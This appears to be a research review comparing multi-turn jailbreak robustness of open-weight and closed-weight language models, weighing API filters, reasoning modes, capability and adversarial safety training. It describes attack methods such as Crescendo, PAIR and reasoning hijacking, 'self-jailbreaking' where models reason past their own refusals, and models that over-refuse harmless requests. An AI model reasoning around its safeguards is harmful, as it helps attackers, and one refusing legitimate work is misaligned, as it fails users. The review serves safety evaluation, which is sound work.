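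Weidener and colleagues' better evidence is that changing the general instructions at the start of the conversation moved refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points on two Claude models, compared with 27 to 87 points on three models from other developers. A filter that ignores those instructions would produce this stability, but so could training. They designed the test prompts to represent legitimate research, so a higher refusal rate on them isn't evidence of greater robustness.

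Another approach is to exclude the prompts that filters blocked. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) tested whether seven models would write code containing links to scam websites. The difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 was statistically significant when filter refusals were counted, but not on the prompts for which all seven models produced code. On those prompts, both models were still significantly safer than the other five. Filters therefore seem to explain some of the differences between providers, but not all. The second comparison also used fewer prompts, which makes a real difference harder to detect, and it left out those that had triggered a filter, which may have been the most dangerous.

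### A result has a date

The changes continued in the regular BioTIER runs that SecureBio began in October 2026. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the hazardous prompts in early October and about 80% a month later. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 began answering many more harmless prompts in early November but kept refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. SecureBio traced both changes to changes in the number of API-level blocks. Anthropic wrote in November that it had been reducing false positives from its classifiers, which fits the change in Opus 5.5.

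A tester can't tell in advance which hosted models will change, and averages can hide the changes. The four models that Marshall and colleagues retested refused an average of 72% of the hazardous prompts both times, although the refusal rates of three of them had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points. Anyone comparing a hosted model with another model should test both at about the same time and publish the test dates.

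These are all results for plain requests, and a filter that blocks more of those may still miss a disguised one.

### What Cisco could and couldn't verify

Conley and Chang say their tests of closed-weight models measure "base-model behavior" rather than the behavior of finished products with content filters. By "base model" they mean the model without a product built around it, not a model before instruction tuning. Cisco can confirm that it added no filters of its own, but it can't confirm from outside that the developers' services had none.

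If Gemini's built-in protections or Anthropic's classifiers were active during Cisco's tests, the closed-weight results measure the models and their filters together. The filters may have rarely blocked anything, since many of Cisco's prompts concerned subjects such as profanity and specialized advice, which a filter for weapons would probably let through. Counts of the error codes and stop reasons would help show how often the filters blocked something, though they would not capture a filter that returns an ordinary-looking refusal.

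Service settings other than filters can also affect the results. Turning on reasoning mode in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn ASR by 45 points in an otherwise identical test, more than the 37-point difference between Cisco's two groups.

Whether the protection comes from the model or from a filter may not matter to someone choosing between hosted services, or to an attacker who has only an API. But a difference between services isn't evidence that closed-weight developers train their models to refuse better. To find out whether they do, a tester needs the developer to turn the filters off, as OpenAI did for SecureBio's pre-release test of GPT-6.2 Astra, and then has to run the same multi-turn attack on that model and on an unfiltered open-weight one.

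## Which training differences have been tested

Even with every filter off, a closed-weight model's better score could have several causes. The developer may have given safety a higher priority, trained the model to reason before answering, made it more capable or trained it on adversarial conversations. There is evidence on each of these explanations, but most of it comes from comparing finished models that differ in several ways at once. The evidence on adversarial conversations is the strongest, because researchers trained models themselves and attacked the same model before and after the training.

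### Developers' priorities

Chang and colleagues explain Cisco's open-weight results by each lab's priorities. They infer from technical reports and model cards that Meta and Alibaba concentrated on capabilities and left safety to the companies that deploy their models, while Google and OpenAI did more of the safety work themselves. Meta, for example, writes that developers are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case".

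They also note which developers describe steps against malicious fine-tuning, which means retraining a model to be harmful, and which don't address safety at all. Set beside the multi-turn attack success rates (ASRs), this gives a rough test of their explanation:

| Developer | Safety in its technical documents | Model | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Steps against malicious fine-tuning | Gemma 3 1B | 25.86% |
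| OpenAI | Steps against malicious fine-tuning | gpt-oss-20b | 39.66% |
| Zhipu AI | Results on safety benchmarks | GLM-4.5-Air | 48.36% |
| Microsoft | Steps against malicious fine-tuning | Phi-4 | 54.20% |
| DeepSeek | Not addressed | DeepSeek V3.1 | 79.65% |
| Alibaba | Not addressed | Qwen3-32B | 86.18% |
| Meta | Steps against malicious fine-tuning | Llama 3.3 70B | 87.02% |
| Mistral | Not addressed, apart from a note that the model has no moderation | Mistral Large 2 | 92.78% |

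The three developers that didn't address safety average 86%, and the four that described steps against malicious fine-tuning average 52%. This fits the explanation, although Meta is a clear exception. The difference could also be chance. If the documents were unrelated to robustness, those three would rank this badly among the seven about 11% of the time.

Gemma's score is the best, but it is the hardest to credit to safety work. Chang and colleagues see the small difference between its single-turn and multi-turn ASRs as a hint of strong safeguards. But a model with strong safeguards should have done better on the simpler single-turn attacks. Gemma's single-turn ASR was 15.33%, higher than the 12.70% of Qwen3-32B, which they classify as capability-focused. On single prompts that manipulate the context, Gemma's rate was 33.7%, close to Mistral Large 2's 35.8% and far above gpt-oss-20b's 5.1%.

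Young's success against the larger Gemma 3 12B also suggests that the 1B model was too weak to help the attacker rather than unusually safe. Without Gemma, the difference between the two groups of developers shrinks from about 35 points to 26.

Technical documents are a poor guide to how a model will behave in conversation. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-20b gives refusal rates of 96.0% to 98.2% under jailbreaks, and Chang and colleagues say their results align closely with it. That is roughly true of the single-turn attack success rate, which was 6.35%, but readers could not have predicted the multi-turn rate of 39.66% from the card. Even if developers' priorities explain the ranking, we can't tell from them what the more careful developers did differently in training.

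### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning in writing before answering could help a model notice that a series of innocent questions is leading somewhere harmful, but the written reasoning could also give an attacker something else to manipulate. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) says it is unclear whether longer thinking helps models resist attacks or whether attacks steer the thinking toward harm from early on.

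The two largest reported effects both favor reasoning. In Cisco's tests, turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn ASR by about half, from 88.30% to 43.47%, and its single-turn ASR by a little under a third, from 34.15% to 23.98%. The larger multi-turn effect is consistent with reasoning helping a model keep track of where a conversation is going. Conley and Chang describe the two versions as one model with a configuration flag, but outsiders can't check this because Grok's weights are private. They also call their study "comparative rather than causal".

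Young reports an even larger drop in attack success rate, from 97% for Kimi K2 to 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and attributes it to "thinking mode". However, Moonshot released the two as separate models, months apart, rather than as one model with a thinking switch, and Young lists them as separate targets. Young says they have the same architecture, parameters and training data. They have the same number of parameters, but training a model to reason changes the values of those parameters, and Moonshot may have added safety examples at the same time. The 55-point difference therefore reflects everything that changed between the two releases. The attack succeeded on 96% of goals against Cogito 2.1, which Young also labels a reasoning model.

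*One Model, Two Modes* (2026) gives a precise definition of a true switch. A model with parameters θ receives an input x and a mode m, which the user sets to on or off, and produces an output y:

y ~ π_θ(· | x, m)

When reasoning is on, the model's output includes its reasoning as well as the answer. The weights are the same in both modes, so a tester can measure the attack success rate (ASR) and the rate of false refusals in each mode and attribute any difference to the mode. However, the developer may have given one mode more safety training than the other.

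Alibaba's Qwen3 models let users turn reasoning on or off, and the results for them are much less favorable. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports a test on 2,000 harmful queries from the public WildJailbreak collection, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Turning on reasoning increased the share of harmful answers at every model size, most of all in the largest model. In *SafeRBench* (2025), reasoning made the smallest Qwen3 model riskier and the mid-sized ones safer, but it also made the 235-billion-parameter model riskier, partly because its unsafe answers were easier to act on. In *The Cost of Thinking* (2025), both open-weight and closed-weight models were easier to jailbreak with reasoning on.

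Wang and colleagues conclude from tests of 20 models that reasoning doesn't make a model inherently more robust, but they didn't test any model both with and without reasoning. Of the three Qwen3 models they tested, the one labeled "Thinking" had the highest average attack success rate. The three also differ in size, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that reasoning improves robustness.

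| Source | Models | Same weights with reasoning on and off? | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conley and Chang | Grok 4.1 Fast | Yes, according to Cisco | Multi-turn ASR fell by 45 points |
| Young | Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking | No | Multi-turn ASR was 55 points lower |
| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | Qwen3 | Yes | More harmful answers at every size |
| *SafeRBench* | Qwen3 | Yes | Safer only in mid-sized models |
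| Wang and colleagues | 20 models | No on/off comparison | No clear advantage |

Young suggests that reasoning helps against general attacks but hurts against attacks aimed at the reasoning itself. Young cites one such attack that hijacked the visible reasoning and cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2%. This distinction doesn't explain the Qwen3 results very well, because WildJailbreak's queries don't target reasoning. But the queries are prewritten, so reasoning may still help against an attacker that escalates over several turns.

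How a developer trains a model to reason may matter more. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that training on harmless reasoning problems can weaken a model's safety, because the model learns to reason its way past its own refusals. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety brought the ASR back down without hurting reasoning ability. Two developers could therefore both add reasoning and end up with different levels of safety, depending on whether they included a few such examples.

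### Capability and size

Closed-weight models are often more capable than the open-weight models in the same study, and capability might make a model harder to fool. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested this with more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They first fine-tuned the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples so that they wouldn't refuse to attack. They then used PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a persuasion attack called PAP on 50 harmful goals, with up to 25 tries per goal. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

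More capable models were better attackers, and attacks became much less successful once the target was more capable than the attacker. To describe this, Panfilov and colleagues convert each score p to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), and define the capability gap as:

capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The typical relationship across their targets was:

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

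For an attacker that scores 62%, about the same as the strongest one in the study, this predicts:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|
| 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 31% |
| 80% | 9% |

By this formula, a difference in capability could produce a gap of almost 60 points between two models with the same kind of safety training. The effect would be especially strong in a test with a weak attacker, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo in Cisco's open-weight campaign.

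The formula describes a correlation. Developers of more capable models may also do more safety training, and Panfilov and colleagues did not measure this directly. Capability fits the targets' vulnerability well (R² = 0.83) only after they exclude four early Llama models that were much more robust than their capability would predict. They suggest that Llama 2 was trained to refuse too readily and that Llama 3 8B had adversarial training. Excluding these models makes capability look more important than it is, because they are the clearest cases of models with more safety training than others of similar capability.

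Davies found a far weaker relationship between capability and robustness. In results from a competition that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Gray Swan, scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies instead credits targeted investment, which includes both external classifiers and extra training, but doesn't separate the two.

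The two results are partly compatible because the studies tested different models and used different attackers. Panfilov and colleagues' targets ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to OpenAI's o3. The competition's models were probably much closer in capability, which would weaken any correlation between capability and robustness. The competition also used human attackers instead of programs. Capability may explain why a small model from 2023 is easier to break than a frontier model, but not much of the difference among frontier models.

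In Cisco's closed-weight campaign, greater capability didn't make OpenAI's larger model safer in conversation. GPT-5.4 had a multi-turn ASR of 24.68%, about twice the 12.18% of the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. The 12.5-point difference is slightly larger than the margin of error even if all the attacks within each conversation succeed or fail together, so it is probably real. GPT-5.4 may write fuller answers, which a judge is more likely to count as harmful, or Mini may have had different safety training.

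Model size seems to matter even less consistently than capability. Young found a correlation of only −0.12 between parameter count and ASR across ten models, and concluded that size doesn't predict robustness. However, a test with ten models can reliably detect only a correlation stronger than about 0.65, and six of these models had ASRs of at least 96%, so their ASRs could hardly vary with size.

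The effect of model size on robustness can also depend on where the attack appears. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) compares reasoning models of different sizes that share a training method. The larger models were more robust when the attack was in the user's message, but less robust when the researchers inserted it into the model's own reasoning.

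### Training on adversarial conversations

Multi-turn attacks may work partly because refusal training contains mostly single requests. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy on two open-weight models, Zephyr 7B and Llama 2 7B. They trained an attacker model to hold conversations of up to five turns with the target. When the target gave a harmful reply, they produced a safer version and trained the target to prefer that version. They judged each reply by how the conversation ended, so the target could learn to avoid early answers that lead to trouble later. They repeated the process three times, also improving the attacker each time.

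| Measure | Zephyr before | Zephyr after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of the MTSA attacker | 74.5% | 23.5% | 50.5% | 24.0% |
| Harmful replies on BeaverTails | 24.5% | 11.5% | 21.5% | 10.4% |
| False-refusal score on XSTest (lower is better) | 0.283 | 0.231 | 0.340 | 0.252 |
| MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness (higher is better) | 6.76 | 6.78 | 5.64 | 5.57 |

The 51-point drop for Zephyr is larger than the 37-point difference between Cisco's open-weight and closed-weight groups, so training of this kind could produce a gap of that size. The two models began 24 points apart and finished half a point apart after the same training, which suggests that most of the original difference came from how their developers had trained them. However, both are small models from 2023, and one attacker may be too weak to reveal any difference that remained.

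The targets were trained against earlier versions of the same attacker, so the first row may overstate the improvement. Guo and colleagues also tested Zephyr with two attacks not used in its training. ActorAttack's ASR fell from 43.5% to 12.5% and RedQueen's from 57.5% to 19.5%, so the gain in robustness evidently wasn't limited to the attacker used in training.

The MTSA paper also compares its method with MART, which similarly alternates between improving the attacker and the target but uses single-turn attacks. After three rounds of MART, the MTSA attacker's success rate was 48.5% on Zephyr and 36.5% on Llama 2. These rates were 25 and 12.5 points higher than after MTSA's training on conversations. The two methods also use different training algorithms, so the conversations may not account for the whole difference.

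The effect on false refusals is unclear, because Guo and colleagues contradict themselves. In their results table, the rate of false refusals falls for both models, as above, but in the text they write that it rose by 5.62%. Either way, the change is small compared with the drop in ASR, but it still matters because a model can lower its ASR simply by refusing more requests of every kind, as Llama 2 seems to have done in Panfilov and colleagues' tests.

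A newer method gets a similar benefit without any multi-turn conversations in the training data. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained five open-weight models, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, on single harmful requests, each paired with a safe reply and a harmful one. Across seven multi-turn attacks, the average ASR was 29.0%, compared with 52.8% for earlier training methods. TRACE had the lowest ASR in all 35 combinations of model and attack.

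TRACE works on individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. To find the tokens that matter for refusing, it compares the model with a copy that has lost its ability to refuse. For each token j in a safe reply, r_j is the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give it. In "I cannot help", this difference may be greatest at "cannot", but the model has to start the sentence with "I" to get there. TRACE therefore also gives each token part of the credit for what follows:

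G_j = r_j + λ × G_{j+1}

Suppose r is 0.5 for "I" and 2 for "cannot", λ is 0.9, and later tokens add no credit. "Cannot" gets a credit of 2, and "I" gets 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3, so training puts more weight on the start of the refusal. In the harmful replies, TRACE lowers the probability of selected tokens and of the model's most likely substitutes for them.

Li and colleagues prove that fitting single-turn examples well can't by itself guarantee safety in conversation, because two models can fit them equally well and still behave very differently over several turns. They also derive a condition under which the training does carry over:

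risk after training ≤ [1 − ρ × (1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

B is the original model's risk in the situations an attack reaches, and ρ is the share of that risk in situations with the same harmful intent as a training example. Δ measures how strongly the training suppressed harmful replies to those examples, and ε allows for differences between an example and a real conversation. L is any new risk that the training creates elsewhere. If Δ = 2, ε = 0.5 and L = 0, training that covers 80% of the original risk limits the remaining risk to 49% of B. If the training covers only 40%, the limit is 75% of B. A developer with a broader collection of harmful requests might therefore gain robustness in conversation without training on conversations.

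TRACE lowered scores on MMLU and HellaSwag by at most 1.23 points. These benchmarks test knowledge and common-sense reasoning, so they don't measure false refusals.

Experiments like these can also make a defense look stronger than it is. According to *ShallowDefend* (2026), some defenses use an automated judge to supply rewards during training, which passes the judge's errors on to the model. If testers then use a similar judge, they will miss the same errors. MTSA avoids the most obvious version of this problem by using GPT-4o to evaluate the results and a different model to supply the training reward. *ShallowDefend*'s test replays scripted conversations, so it doesn't cover attackers that adapt to replies, which the paper lists as an open limitation.

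All these experiments add training to models that could already refuse. They show the effect of extra training, but not how much of a commercial model's robustness came from its developer's own adversarial training. To measure that directly, researchers would need to retrain a model without its safety examples, which requires public training data.

### Open-weight and closed-weight models from one developer

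Comparing open-weight and closed-weight models from the same developer reduces differences in staff, methods and policies. The most useful pairs would be OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-5 models, and Google's Gemma and Gemini models.

The evidence on these pairs is incomplete. The poetry study by Bisconti and colleagues compared the OpenAI models, but only with single prompts. Young's multi-turn test included gpt-oss but no GPT-5 model, while Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 but not gpt-oss. The AMT-X study compared Gemma with Gemini on only seven goals.

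Cisco tested open-weight and closed-weight models from both OpenAI and Google, but in separate campaigns. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b had a higher multi-turn attack success rate (40%) than its four closed-weight models (12% to 25%). Google's results were the reverse, with 26% for the open-weight Gemma 3 1B and 73% for the closed-weight Gemini 3 Pro, though Gemma's small size makes this comparison weak evidence about Google's training.

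Alibaba provides a better comparison, because Wang and colleagues ran the same text attacks on three of its models:

| Alibaba model | Weights | Average ASR, 19 single-turn attacks | Average ASR, 7 multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | closed | 37.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | open | 44.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | open | 51.8% | 42.4% |

Qwen3-Max outperforms the average of the two open-weight models by about 11 points on single-turn attacks, but has almost no advantage on multi-turn ones. The gap also narrowed on multi-turn attacks across Wang and colleagues' full group of models. Training against familiar jailbreak prompts could again be the reason, as could a filter on the service that runs Qwen3-Max. The Qwen3-Max comparison involves only three models, and one multi-turn attack succeeded every time on all of them, but it is a reason to doubt that a company always keeps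 its most robust training for its closed-weight models.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish refusal rates and benchmark scores but mostly keep their refusal training data private. Panfilov and colleagues suggest comparing models by how much computation was spent on safety training instead of by general capability, but developers rarely disclose that amount.

Conley and Chang want developers to document how settings such as reasoning mode, temperature (which controls how random the replies are) and optional safeguards affect safety. They welcome Anthropic's public risk reports but note that these concentrate on catastrophic capabilities. A customer couldn't learn from them how a model's multi-turn ASR changes with its settings.

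To explain a gap between two models, researchers would need to know at least:

- how many safety examples each developer used, and how many of them were conversations
- which attack methods the examples covered, since a model may do well against an attack only because it has practiced on it
- whether the developer gave the same safety training to the model with reasoning on and off
- how many harmless requests the model began to refuse as a result

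Because gpt-oss has open weights, anyone can study how it behaves or look for the parts of the model involved in refusing, but the weights contain no record of the training examples that produced that behavior.

### An experiment that would isolate training

Researchers could measure the effect of safety training without any company's help by starting with a base model whose training data are fully public. They would give four copies the same instruction tuning and vary only the safety examples. One copy would get none, one would get refusals of single requests, one would get refusals within adversarial conversations, and one would get a mixture. The three copies with safety examples should all get the same number of safety tokens, rather than the same number of examples, because a conversation is much longer than a single request.

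Two training runs with the same data can produce somewhat different models, so the researchers should train each version several times. They should attack every version with the same adaptive attacker and budget, without filters, and include at least one attack method that was not used in training. People should label a sample of replies from each version, in case the judge makes different errors on different versions. The test should also include harmless conversations about sensitive subjects, to catch a version that becomes safer only by refusing more.

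With about 350 goals per version, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack success rates of 30% and 40%. Repeating the experiment with a larger base model, and with reasoning on and off, would show whether the effect of the training depends on model size or reasoning.

This would show what safety training can do, but explaining the existing gap would require a developer's cooperation. OpenAI, for example, could apply the safety training it used for GPT-5.4 to the base version of gpt-oss-120b. An outside tester could then attack the new model, the original gpt-oss-120b and an unfiltered GPT-5.4 in the same harness. If the new model resisted about as well as GPT-5.4, safety training would explain most of the difference between the two releases. If it did no better than the original gpt-oss-120b, something else, such as capability, would have to explain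 the difference.
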